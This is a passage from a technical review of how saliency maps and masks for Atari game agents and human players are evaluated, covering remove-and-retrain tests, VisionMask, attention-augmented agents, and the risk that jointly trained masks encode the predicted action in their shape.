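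But the frozen model did use those 12 features. All 16 features share the same random noise, so a linear model predicts best when it gives the signal-free features weights that cancel the noise in the others. Removing them therefore makes its predictions worse. The frozen test correctly showed that the model depended on the removed features, even though the ranking misidentified where the signal lay.

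### Keep-and-retrain and redundancy

Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the highest-ranked pixels, hiding the rest and retraining. They found that this version, keep-and-retrain, separated good maps from bad ones much less clearly than removal did. Krauss and Yairi's action-prediction test has the same structure as keep-and-retrain.

The table gives accuracy on Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes) with only a tenth of each picture left. "Top" means the map's highest-ranked tenth, and "bottom" means its lowest-ranked tenth, left after removing the top 90%. On complete pictures, the networks scored 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food 101.

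| Ranking | Birdsnap, top | Birdsnap, bottom | Food 101, top | Food 101, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24% | 38.12% | 68.13% | 68.37% |
| Gradient | 57.51% | 56.08% | 78.82% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64% | 60.30% | 82.35% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64% | 65.02% | 83.30% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32% | 12.40% | 73.05% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 55.03% | 9.23% | 74.24% | 15.69% |

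(The last three rows are the versions built on plain gradients.)

With SmoothGrad, the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels and the lowest-ranked tenth were almost equally useful. This is partly because SmoothGrad gives both positive and negative scores, so the bottom of its ranking holds the most strongly negative pixels, which can be as informative as the most strongly positive ones. VarGrad has no negative scores, and its bottom tenth was nearly useless. It separates informative pixels from uninformative ones far better than SmoothGrad, but a tester who looked only at the "top" columns would rank it below the plain gradient.

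Redundancy explains much of this. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so many different selections of a tenth of the pixels are enough to identify the bird. Suppose a state has 100 features, and ten of them are identical copies of the one fact that determines a two-way decision. If the tester keeps only a map's top ten features, the map scores 100% whether those ten include every copy or just one. Ten features chosen at random include at least one copy 67% of the time, which gives an accuracy of about 84% if the predictor guesses in the remaining cases.

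A keep test gives a map full credit for finding one sufficient set, but a removal test gives it no credit unless it finds every copy. If the tester removes each map's top ten features, accuracy falls to 50% for the complete map but stays at 100% for a map that found only nine of the ten copies.

Hooker and colleagues kept at least 10% of each picture, and the differences between maps grew as they kept less. On Birdsnap, excluding the random and edge-detecting controls, the maps' scores ranged from about 57% to 66% with half the pixels kept and from about 48% to 65% with a tenth kept. A test that keeps only 2% may separate maps even better. Atari screens are also less redundant than photographs in one respect, because a ball covers only a few pixels. On an encoded grid like Krauss and Yairi's, however, several neighbouring cells can each contain information about the same ball, so a mask can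 miss the cell directly over the ball and still preserve the action.

### VisionMask and the frozen policy

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) apply the frozen-policy test to trained agents. Their method, VisionMask, is a network that takes a state and outputs a separate map for each available action. To train it, they feed masked states to the agent, whose weights stay fixed, and use the agent's responses to adjust VisionMask.

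VisionMask is trained so that the map for the action the agent chose should preserve that action, while the maps for other actions should make the chosen action less likely. When the agent receives only what the maps leave out, its preferences should be close to uniform. The training loss also includes a penalty on area to discourage VisionMask from keeping the whole screen.

Zuo and colleagues measure accuracy with the agreement formula above, using the map for the chosen action as the mask. They test on about 1,000 to 2,000 states from each of six environments: Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the 3D shooting game VizDoom and the motorway driving simulator Highway-env. They also measure each map's sparseness with the Gini index, which is 0% when every pixel has the same score and approaches 100% when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. Each cell below gives accuracy, then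 the Gini index.

| Environment | VisionMask | Explainer | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9%; 82.3% | 92.2%; 81.2% | 78.7%; 98.3% | 80.5%; 2.0% |
| Enduro | 98.7%; 80.0% | 90.2%; 81.2% | 88.1%; 90.2% | 90.3%; 0.5% |
| Seaquest | 99.6%; 97.6% | 95.3%; 97.5% | 90.1%; 97.7% | 92.0%; 1.4% |
| MsPacman | 98.7%; 89.5% | 97.6%; 81.2% | 84.5%; 96.6% | 92.6%; 0.6% |
| VizDoom | 87.8%; 47.8% | 84.2%; 65.5% | 72.1%; 96.4% | 83.8%; 0.5% |
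| Highway-env | 98.1%; 84.8% | 95.0%; 83.9% | 77.8%; 80.5% | 82.5%; 0.6% |

VisionMask also had the best insertion and deletion scores, except in Super Mario Bros, where RISE did slightly better on deletion. Some of this lead is expected, because Zuo and colleagues train VisionMask to preserve the agent's action and then test whether it does. Noise Sensitivity and SARFA are not trained to do this, and both had an accuracy of only 16.9% in Super Mario Bros. Explainer, a method from research on image classifiers, is a fairer comparison because it also trains a mask network against a frozen model.

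A saliency map can score high accuracy without singling out the important parts of the input. RISE's accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 92.6%, but its maps were almost uniform. If every mask value is 0.5, for example, the agent receives a paler version of the whole screen with every object still in place. A mask of all 1s would score 100% without distinguishing any part of the screen from the rest. A fair comparison between maps therefore has to hold the activation rate fixed.

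The Gini index is only a partial substitute for an activation rate. For a mask made only of 0s and 1s, it equals one minus the activation rate, so a sparseness of 97.6% would mean the mask kept 2.4% of the pixels. But VisionMask's values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and halving every value in a map leaves the index unchanged. The most useful comparisons in the table are between methods with nearly equal sparseness. In Seaquest, VisionMask, Explainer and LIME all had a sparseness between 97.5% and 97.7%, and VisionMask's accuracy was 4.3 points above Explainer's and 9.5 above LIME's. VisionMask was also more accurate than Explainer at similar sparseness in Super Mario Bros, Enduro and Highway-env. In VizDoom, VisionMask's maps were less sparse than Explainer's, so its higher accuracy there is harder to interpret.

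### Replacing objects with background

Zuo and colleagues normally fill hidden regions with the game's background. According to their appendices, they use the background colour of the current state in Super Mario Bros and Enduro, an image of the empty sea combined with the background of the oxygen bar in Seaquest, and a constant blue in MsPacman. Hiding a shark in Seaquest therefore leaves empty water, which the agent can handle more easily than a black patch. Filling an entire Pong screen with zeros, as Xiong and colleagues did, is a much larger change.

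They compared four fills in Super Mario Bros:

| Fill | Accuracy | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8% | 67.5% | 20.4% | 62.3% |
| Black | 95.9% | 51.7% | 16.8% | 28.5% |
| Dataset mean | 97.6% | 54.5% | 18.2% | 45.5% |
| Blur | 94.4% | 56.9% | 25.0% | 56.6% |

Zuo and colleagues choose background because it gives the best balance, but the evidence for its accuracy is uncertain. Background is their default fill, and its accuracy is 95.9% in their main results, but this comparison lists that figure for black. They may have swapped the two entries. The default's sparseness is also 82.3% in the main results but 62.3% here. Even if the entries are correct, the fills differ by only 3.4 points in accuracy, and the maps made with black were much less concentrated than those made with background. The comparison therefore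 has the same problem as the one with RISE.

Zuo and colleagues add examples in which removing a highlighted object changes the agent's action. When they remove a carnivorous plant from in front of Mario, the agent jumps right instead of moving left. They also showed 63 people nine state-action pairs with VisionMask's maps, and over 89% found the maps helpful. Unlike the object removals, which are evidence about the agent, the survey is evidence only that the maps are plausible to people.

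### How blurring can improve a retraining score

A retrained predictor responds to whatever information the mask leaves in the data, including differences unrelated to the model under study. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, demonstrate this by blurring finished saliency maps before running ROAR. The blur uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model.

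Blurring the maps nevertheless improved most scores. Song and colleagues tested nine kinds of map, including random and edge-detecting ones, on three image datasets, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Under ROAR, a map is better if removing the pixels it ranks highest lowers accuracy more. Blurring lowered average accuracy in 76 of the 81 comparisons. Max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest score nearby and also makes maps smoother, lowered it in 74. Many of the differences were small. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant of ROAR that fills the gaps differently so that the mask's shape leaks less information.

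A saliency map can score better under ROAR while revealing less about the model. Suppose the input is two coin flips and the label is the result of the first. One model's map ranks the first flip highest, and another model's map ranks the second highest. Removing the top-ranked flip and retraining gives 50% accuracy for the first model and 100% for the second. If both maps are replaced with one that always ranks the first flip highest, accuracy is 50% for both. The ROAR score improves, even though the new map is the same for both models and reveals nothing about either.

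In photographs, the effect comes from the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from each photograph in a set of bird pictures, and a retrained network still reached 62% accuracy. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 5%. Removing scattered pixels leaves samples from all over the bird, while removing a large rectangle can take away the whole bird. Blurring a map joins its high-scoring pixels into patches, so the removed area becomes more like the rectangle. Across the unblurred maps, a single measure of smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy after retraining.

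Song and colleagues tested only removal. A keep test may have the opposite bias and favor scattered maps, because a scattered 10% samples the whole picture, unlike a compact 10%. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this. They observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to mark whole objects, while the other methods spread their scores more widely. These two methods did best under removal, but did worse than SmoothGrad when only the highest-scoring 10% was kept.

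The same bias could affect Krauss and Yairi's comparison of masks. Their TIOA maps are blurred by design, so the cells kept under a TIOA mask tend to form compact patches, while those kept under a CTR mask can be anywhere. If CTR masks preserve more accuracy at the same activation rate, part of the advantage could come from the cells being more spread out.

Song and colleagues suggest reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside ROAR scores, and don't recommend abandoning ROAR. Their suggestion is compatible with Sarpong and Commey's defence of retraining, because controlling for unfamiliar inputs doesn't remove the influence of the mask's shape.

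### Models with a built-in mask

Another approach is to build the mask into the model, so that the part that makes the decision receives only what the mask lets through. This removes the need to choose a separate predictor. It also partly guarantees that the explanation is faithful, since the decision cannot use information that the mask blocks.

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) presents an Atari agent of this kind. The agent encodes the screen as a grid of 27 by 20 locations. Four attention maps assign weights to the locations, and the weights in each map sum to 1. For each map, the agent multiplies the features at every location by that location's weight and adds up the results. The part that chooses the action receives these four sums instead of the grid. Even with this restriction, the agent's median score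 over 57 games was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a standard network without attention.

Small weights can leak information here too, because many of them together can make up a large share of the total. If one of the 540 locations has a weight of 0.2 and the others share the rest equally, each of the others has only about 0.0015, but together they have 80% of the total. Mott and colleagues therefore set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest and let the trained agent play. The table gives the agent's score as a percentage of its score with the original weights, over 15 runs of each version.

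| Game | Score after removing small weights |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pacman | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

Mott and colleagues conclude that performance does not degrade and that the agent mostly uses the regions of high attention. The results are consistent with this, but the margins are wide enough to allow a loss of 10% or 20% in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. A similar total score also doesn't show that the agent chose the same actions.

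They also inserted a fish into the picture in Seaquest, at a time and place where none had appeared during training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the image, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that an attended object can influence the action, though it doesn't show that attention covers everything that influences the action.

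The maps also leave out some information that can affect the action. Each location can contain information from elsewhere on the screen and from earlier frames, as with Krauss and Yairi's grid. The part that chooses the action also has its own memory and receives the previous action and reward directly. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

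Masking the raw image hides regions before a network can mix their information with the rest. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train one network to produce a mask and another to classify the image with the masked regions replaced by noise. The noise has the same average brightness and spread as the image. The classifier also trains on unmasked images, so it can classify both versions.

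On ImageNet, the model's accuracy was 68.02% with the mask and 69.76% without it, compared with 70.22% for an ordinary classifier of the same type. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny pictures, from 73.81% without the mask to 67.04% with it. On the 500 ImageNet pictures that Formby and colleagues used to test faithfulness, the average mask value was about 50%, far above the activation rates in Krauss and Yairi's test.

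Formby and colleagues describe the masks as faithful to the masked prediction "by nature". Masking guarantees that the classifier's answer comes from the masked picture, but it does not show which visible parts the classifier used. When a mask keeps half the picture, there are many possibilities. Intermediate mask values leave pixels partly visible. As with the CTR network, a hidden region can also influence the answer by changing what the mask keeps.

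The answer on the unmasked picture has no such guarantee, so Formby and colleagues test it separately with insertion and deletion, comparing the mask with Occlusion Sensitivity. The insertion scores were almost equal, at 57.46% for the mask and 57.20% for Occlusion. On deletion, where lower is better, the mask scored 16.01% and Occlusion 18.66%. They also suggest comparing the masked and unmasked answers for each picture, because if they differ, something outside the mask affected the unmasked answer.

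As with RISE, accuracy is an unreliable guide here. When Formby and colleagues removed the loss term that limits mask size, masked accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from about 67% to 74.92%, but the masks became almost uniformly white and the insertion score fell from 61.06% to 27.35%. In ultrasound scans, the model met the size limit mostly by masking the black border around the image, and often kept the centre of the scan whole. Even with the limit, a tester has to check whether the mask removed anything the classifier could have used.

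## How a mask's shape can reveal the action

A mask network that receives the whole state can infer the action before selecting which cells to keep, so its selection can reveal the action. A predictor trained on the masked states can then learn to predict the action from the pattern of kept and hidden cells, ignoring what the kept cells contain. Its accuracy would be high even if those cells had nothing to do with the decision.

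The ten-cell game can show this with two actions, left and right. Excluding the five states in which the paddle is already under the ball leaves 20, and the correct action is left in ten of them and right in the other ten. An empty cell holds a 1, a cell with a ball or paddle holds a 2, and the mask replaces hidden cells with 0. At an activation rate of 10%, the mask keeps one cell. If it always keeps the ball's cell, the best possible predictor is correct in 80% of states, because the paddle usually has to go left when the ball is near the left edge.

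Suppose instead that the mask network keeps the top-left corner whenever the action is left and the top-right corner whenever it is right. The predictor receives a single non-zero number and can infer the action from which side it is on, so accuracy is 100%, even though the visible cell is empty in 12 of the 20 states.

A person looking at that map would notice that it marks empty corners. Other codes are harder to spot. If the network keeps the ball for "left" and the paddle for "right", the map always marks an object that matters in the game. The predictor only has to check whether the visible cell is in the top or bottom row to score 100% again.

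### How much a mask can carry

There are about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 9 cells from a grid of 441, so the choice can carry about 60 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of that number). An Atari joystick and button allow 18 actions, and identifying one of them takes only log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits. Even a mask that kept one cell could carry more than enough information, since its 441 possible positions amount to 8.8 bits.

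These figures are upper limits. A code for the action would fit in the mask, but training may not find one. A leak also can't raise accuracy above what the full state allows, because the mask network can only pass on information about the action that it computes from the state. But a leak can make accuracy at 2% activation almost the same as accuracy at 100%, and the results would look the same if a few cells really did contain everything relevant.

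### One pixel per digit

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) study explanation methods that jointly train a selector, which chooses the features to keep, and a predictor, which receives only those features. Training penalizes the selector for each feature it keeps. They prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the pair gets its best training score when the selector keeps at most one feature.

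In the proof, the selector does the classification itself. It assigns a different feature to each label and keeps the one that stands for its answer, and the predictor looks up the label that goes with that feature. More generally, with D features and K labels, the code needs at most J features, where J is the smallest number for which

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, J) ≥ K.

C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features from D. With 441 cells and 18 actions, J is 1, because keeping no cell or one cell already gives 442 different masks. Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to labels that the input doesn't fully determine, where each mask can represent a set of probabilities, such as 70% left and 30% right. This matters for human play because people don't always act the same way in similar states.

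They also show the effect in practice on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They trained L2X, an existing method of this kind, to keep one of each image's 784 pixels. Its predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits this well, so the predictor must have relied mostly on the pixel's position.

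### Features that decide which others matter

A mask network can also leave out a feature that affects every decision. For example, a paddle game might have a lamp, a ball and a coin, and the player has to catch the ball when the lamp is on and the coin when it is off. The mask network can keep the paddle and the ball when the lamp is on, and the paddle and the coin when it is off. The predictor then moves the paddle towards whichever object is visible and is always correct. The lamp never appears in the map, although switching it would often change the action.

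Jethani and colleagues call features like the lamp control flow features. They prove that when each branch of a decision uses a different set of features, an explanation gets a better training score by leaving out any feature that only selects the branch. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging should be used to predict whether a patient will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation could mark the relevant scan each time but never troponin.

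In three artificial datasets with 11 features, one feature decided which of the others affected the outcome, so a correct explanation would always include it. Three jointly trained methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) reports the same problem on similar data and explains how a zero can become a code. If the deciding feature matters only through its sign, the selector can hide it whenever it is positive, and the predictor can learn that a zero in that position means "positive". When positive and negative values are equally common, this strategy omits the feature half the time. The method INVASE included it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

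### An evaluator trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose to score masks with a separate model, EVAL-X, that has never trained on the selector's choices. In the terms used for games, they train a model q to maximize

the average of log q(a | s masked by r),

where a is the recorded action in state s, and r is a random mask that keeps each feature with probability ½. The average runs over all the recorded states and over many random masks. After training, the tester gives q the states masked by the selector and measures its accuracy.

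The random masks prevent the leak because they are drawn independently of the state and the action. During training, a kept cell in the left corner is as common in "right" states as in "left" ones, so its position gives no information about the action, and the model can use only the contents of the kept cells. For any fixed set of cells R, the model gets the best average score by predicting the true probability of each action given the contents of those cells, P(a | s_R). Training on all possible sets therefore pushes q towards that probability for every set.

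A predictor trained on the selector's own masks learns the probability of an action given both the contents of the kept cells and the fact that the selector chose them. That choice can itself help predict the action. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding by this extra predictive power, which the values shown in the explanation can't account for. Retraining the predictor, as ROAR does, doesn't remove encoding, because the new predictor can also learn what the choice of cells reveals about the action.

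The table compares the two kinds of predictor, each as good as possible, on the two-action game with one cell kept. Ties count as half correct.

| Cell the mask keeps | Predictor trained on these masks | Evaluator trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, always | 80% | 80% |
| Left corner for "left", right corner for "right" | 100% | 40% |
| Ball for "left", paddle for "right" | 100% | 80% |

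With the corner code, the evaluator does worse than guessing. The mask shows the top-left corner only when the action is left. But that corner is slightly more likely to be empty when the ball is to the right of the paddle, so when the evaluator sees it empty, it answers "right".

On MNIST, Jethani and colleagues compared L2X and INVASE with their own method, REAL-X. REAL-X trains the selector using a predictor that learns from random masks, so a code in the mask would not improve the selector's score. They also built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimization procedure and penalty but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

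| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell to roughly chance. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7, so an empty or nearly empty mask was itself a clue to the digit. The gap of about 30 points between BASE-X and REAL-X is good evidence that joint training causes the problem, though the comparison favours REAL-X because its selector trained with a predictor of the same kind as the evaluator. In a separate test on chest X-rays with two possible diagnoses, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

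### When the evaluator is unreliable

REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks that keep half the features, which are very different from a mask that keeps 2% of them. Ellinson and colleagues object that the predictor could perform worse when it receives very few features. They also note that it has to perform well on every possible subset, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features.

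The evidence comes from small artificial datasets. REAL-X's predictions quickly got worse as the penalty for keeping features increased, and they were best when it kept the most features. Part of that decline may come from losing useful features, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of unfamiliar masks.

The objection is stronger for a large grid than for the data on which they raised it. With 11 features, about 3% of random half-masks keep two features or fewer, so the predictor regularly trains on sparse inputs. With 441 cells, a half-mask keeps 220 on average, with a standard deviation of 10.5. A mask with 9 cells (a rate of 2%) is 20 standard deviations below the average, and one with 71 cells (16%) is 14 below. The evaluator would essentially never train on such masks. If it scored badly at 2%, the cause could be a leak or an unfamiliar input. The same doubt applies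 to the 11.4% on MNIST, but the case against L2X doesn't depend on that number, because a predictor couldn't reach 96% from the value of one pixel alone.

Jethani and colleagues checked their evaluator, EVAL-X, against a stricter standard by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets of features in the 11-feature data. They scored how well each model separated two outcomes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. EVAL-X never scored more than 0.03 below the separate models. The same check is impossible for 441 cells, because there are far too many subsets to train a model for each.

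An evaluator's scores can also be too high. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) inflated EVAL-X scores on text with simple methods that encode the label in the explanation. This can happen in the two-action game if the mask network sees both the ball and the paddle but keeps only one that, seen alone, points to the correct action. If the ball is in column 3 and the paddle in column 4, the network keeps the paddle, because a paddle that far right usually has to go left. In each of the 20 states, at least one of the two objects points to the correct action, so the evaluator scores 100% from one cell.

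In the six states where both objects are in columns 2 to 4, no single cell determines the action. The evaluator responds to real content, but the mask network selected that content to support an answer it had already computed. A random-mask evaluator can therefore miss one-sided selections of evidence, although it catches codes based on arbitrary positions.

### Hiding the mask itself

A tester can also try to hide the mask's shape from the network. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) starts with a task in which a network has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A reasonable saliency map marks the object. If the tester removes the marked pixels and retrains the network, it can still find the answer from the location of the hole, so accuracy doesn't drop and the map wrongly looks bad.

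They divide the information that the altered image contains about the label into parts:

total = feature information + mask information − mitigator.

Feature information is what the pixel values add about the action for someone who already has the mask. Mask information is what the mask reveals on its own. The mitigator, which is subtracted from the mask information, is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the altered image. If every hidden pixel has the same recognizable value, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the mitigator is zero and nothing is subtracted. With the corner code in the two-action game, the total is 1 bit, all of it mask information.

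Rong and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, as black-and-white patterns. The network's accuracy reached almost 80% for one type of saliency map, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete photographs. When they filled the hidden pixels with the average colour, a second small network could tell filled pixels from original ones almost without error.

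The remedy, ROAD, replaces each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also hidden, ROAD solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise. The small network was much worse at identifying these pixels.

The new fill also made the test more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with the fixed colour and 0.61 with ROAD's fill. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues conclude that testers can skip retraining, which cuts the computing time to about 1% of ROAR's.

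ROAD relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, which limits it to images, as Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) note in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. It would probably suit an Atari screen with a few cells hidden, since a hidden ball on a black background would be replaced with black. But at a 2% activation rate, ROAD would have to estimate 432 of the 441 cells from the other 9. Each estimate is an average of its surroundings, so before the noise is added, the highest and lowest values on the grid can only be at kept cells. A network might use these extremes to find the kept cells.

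Ellinson and colleagues replace hidden features with values drawn at random from each feature's distribution, so no single value marks a feature as hidden. Their method included the deciding feature in a median of 100% of cases. They point out that ideal replacement values would also fit the visible features. Values drawn independently don't do this, so on a grid where neighbouring cells are closely related, a predictor might learn to recognize the values that don't fit their neighbours.

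### Could the Atari masks leak?

A leak is possible in Krauss and Yairi's experiment because the CTR network receives the full stack of frames, trains jointly with an action predictor, and gets its final score from new predictors trained on its masks. Joint training uses the prediction error to adjust the mask network directly, so it reinforces any pattern of kept cells that helps prediction, whether through its contents or its shape. Krauss and Yairi say that locations hidden by the mask can still influence which features it keeps, and that high accuracy doesn't mean the kept features were the only information used to choose the mask.

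None of this shows that a leak occurred. Learning to keep the useful cells may have been easier than learning a code. The penalty also differs from the one in the one-feature proof. Once the average activation is below the limit, keeping less does not reduce the penalty further, so the penalty does not push the CTR network to shrink its masks to a single cell that reveals the action. But nine cells are more than enough to hold a mixture of content and code, and Krauss and Yairi report no test that would separate the two.

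The blending step offers some protection against a leak during joint training, because it fills hidden cells with another state's features, but the corner code shows that a leak is still possible. Suppose the correct action is left in the target state and right in the other state. The top-right corner then matters for the other state but not for the target, so the blending formula sets it to zero. The predictor can learn that a zero in that corner means the target's action is left. If both states have the same correct action, no zero appears and the predictor can only guess. With the two actions equally common, the zeros alone would allow 75% accuracy. The predictors used for the final scores train on masked states without blending, so a code would be easier for them to use.

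In Freeway, for example, the human masks shift from the chicken to the road and cars when the chicken sets off. Their shape, or even the number of cells they keep, may therefore reveal whether the player is waiting or crossing, which is a large part of what there is to predict. The shift could be a code for the action, but faithful masks would also shift this way if cars matter mainly to a player who is crossing, so it is hard to tell which is happening by looking at the maps.

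A leak would also affect the comparison with gaze. Training on gaze does not reward the TIOA network for encoding actions, although people may look towards where they are about to move. If the CTR masks contain a code, some of their advantage over the TIOA masks comes from it.

### Checking for a leak

The simplest check is to predict the action from the mask alone, as Rong and colleagues did with photographs. For each recorded state, the tester would run the finished CTR network and replace the 32 numbers in each cell with a single 1 for the top 9 cells and a single 0 for the rest. The tester would then train a new predictor to infer the recorded actions from these patterns. They could compare its accuracy on held-out states with the accuracy of always choosing the most common action, and with that of the predictor that received the cells' contents.

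A high score would not prove that the masks contain a code. In the ten-cell game, a mask that always keeps the ball and the paddle shows where both are, so a predictor can find the action from the mask alone with 100% accuracy. Any good map of a game about positions will reveal some of those positions. A low score would be more reassuring, but the masks could still contain a code that can be read only together with the visible contents.

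The other check is to train the evaluator on random masks at the rates used in the test, instead of on half-masks. The tester would keep 9, 18, 35 or 71 cells, chosen regardless of the state, train one predictor on the masked states, and then give it the CTR masks. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) applies the same principle to photographs. It draws masks independently of the image and its label, and uses the same kind of masking in training and testing.

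Training only on scattered masks would be slow, because nine random cells include any particular pair, such as the ball's cell and the paddle's, about once in 2,700 masks. Krauss and Yairi's recordings for three of the games have 80,000 training states each, so a given pair would appear together about 30 times per pass. The tester could draw new masks on every pass, using a mix of scattered cells, compact patches and masks that the CTR network produced for other, randomly chosen states. Masks from other states have realistic shapes that are unrelated to the current action.

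If this evaluator did nearly as well on the CTR masks as the predictors trained on them, a positional code could explain little of those predictors' accuracy. If it did much worse, the tester would need to check whether the evaluator was simply weak. One way is to pick a few fixed sets of nine cells, use each set as the mask for every state, and train a separate predictor on each. The shape of a fixed mask can't reveal the action because it is the same for every state, so if the evaluator did worse than those predictors on the fixed masks, the gap would measure its weakness.

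## Accuracy at each activation rate in six Atari games

Krauss and Yairi ran their masking test on six Atari games. The player drives a racing car in Enduro, steers a submarine in Seaquest, and flies a plane that has to refuel as it travels up a river in Riverraid. In Space Invaders the player moves a cannon beneath rows of aliens, in MsPacman the player runs through a maze chased by ghosts, and in Freeway the player guides a chicken across a road. For each game, Krauss and Yairi trained new predictors on masked states and measured the predictors' accuracy on states left out of training.

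### The recorded play

The human play comes from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of four amateur players in 20 games, with 117 hours of play and nearly 8 million actions in total. At the normal speed of 60 frames a second, recordings of human play pair actions with the wrong states, because a person takes about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. In one Breakout example, the player moved the paddle 17 frames after the state that required the move.

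Zhang and colleagues therefore paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key, though holding a key down ran the game at 20 frames a second. The pauses let a tester treat each action as a response to the state recorded with it. This is less true when a key is held down, since a normal reaction time still covers five or six frames at that speed. The slower pace also raised scores well above those in earlier studies of human play, so the recordings reflect careful decisions more than quick reflexes.

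For the agents' play, Krauss and Yairi used one agent per game that had already finished training.

### The accuracy curves

A prediction counts as right only if the predictor's top choice matches the recorded action, however close its second choice came.

Krauss and Yairi measured accuracy at activation rates of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 1.0. Each game has three curves: human play under CTR masks, human play under TIOA masks, and the agent's play under CTR masks. The plots have no curve for randomly chosen cells, so they don't show how much accuracy nine random cells would allow. They also have no point between 0.16 and 1.0, where a curve might still be rising.

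Accuracy rose with the activation rate in every game except Freeway. At full activation, accuracy varied from game to game but was generally similar for people and agents. This is a little surprising because the human recordings mix several players, who may have different habits.

As a percentage of the maximum, masking lowered accuracy about twice as much for the agents' play as for human play. The confidence intervals were wide because the games differed a lot. Krauss and Yairi take the larger drop as support for the view that agents spread their attention over more of the screen.

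They connect the result with *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which compared agents' saliency maps with predicted human gaze. Agents trained to weight distant rewards heavily responded to things like the number of lives left in Breakout, which people rarely looked at. This fits the idea that agents have broader attention than people, but as Guo and colleagues point out, gaze data don't capture what people track from memory, so they probably make human attention look narrower than it is.

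### Why the trained mask does better than gaze

CTR masks allowed more accurate predictions of human actions than TIOA masks when the same share of the grid was visible. At an activation rate of 16%, accuracy was on average 3.9 percentage points higher with CTR masks over the six games, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 6.9 points. A one-sided paired t-test gave p = 0.0093.

A CTR mask should score higher in this comparison because it was trained to preserve action prediction, which is what the test measures, whereas the TIOA network learned only to predict where people look.

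The two aims differ most in how they treat the object that the player controls. In Space Invaders, the TIOA map mostly marks the attacking aliens and leaves out the cannon. A player knows roughly where the cannon is without looking at it, but a predictor that receives only the aliens lacks this information, which often determines which way to move. A gaze mask can therefore lower accuracy by leaving out something the player already knew. Similarly, the TIOA map for Enduro marks the distant road, while the CTR map also marks the player's car.

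Krauss and Yairi describe the advantage as a property of a mask trained on actions and say it isn't evidence that attention away from the gaze is required. The masks also differ in ways unrelated to attention. CTR masks can keep more cells in some states than in others and spread those cells more widely, and their shape may reveal the action.

### The 97% rule

To summarize each curve, Krauss and Yairi find the lowest activation rate at which accuracy reaches 97% of its maximum. They then limit this rate to between 0.02 and 0.16 and use it to set the masks for their later analysis of the maps. The table gives these rates, with the approximate number of cells out of 441 in brackets.

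| Game | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 0.065 (29) | 0.078 (34) |
| Freeway | 0.024 (11) | 0.020 (9) |
| MsPacman | 0.112 (49) | 0.066 (29) |
| Seaquest | 0.054 (24) | 0.020 (9) |
| Space Invaders | 0.059 (26) | 0.033 (15) |
| Riverraid | 0.064 (28) | 0.048 (21) |

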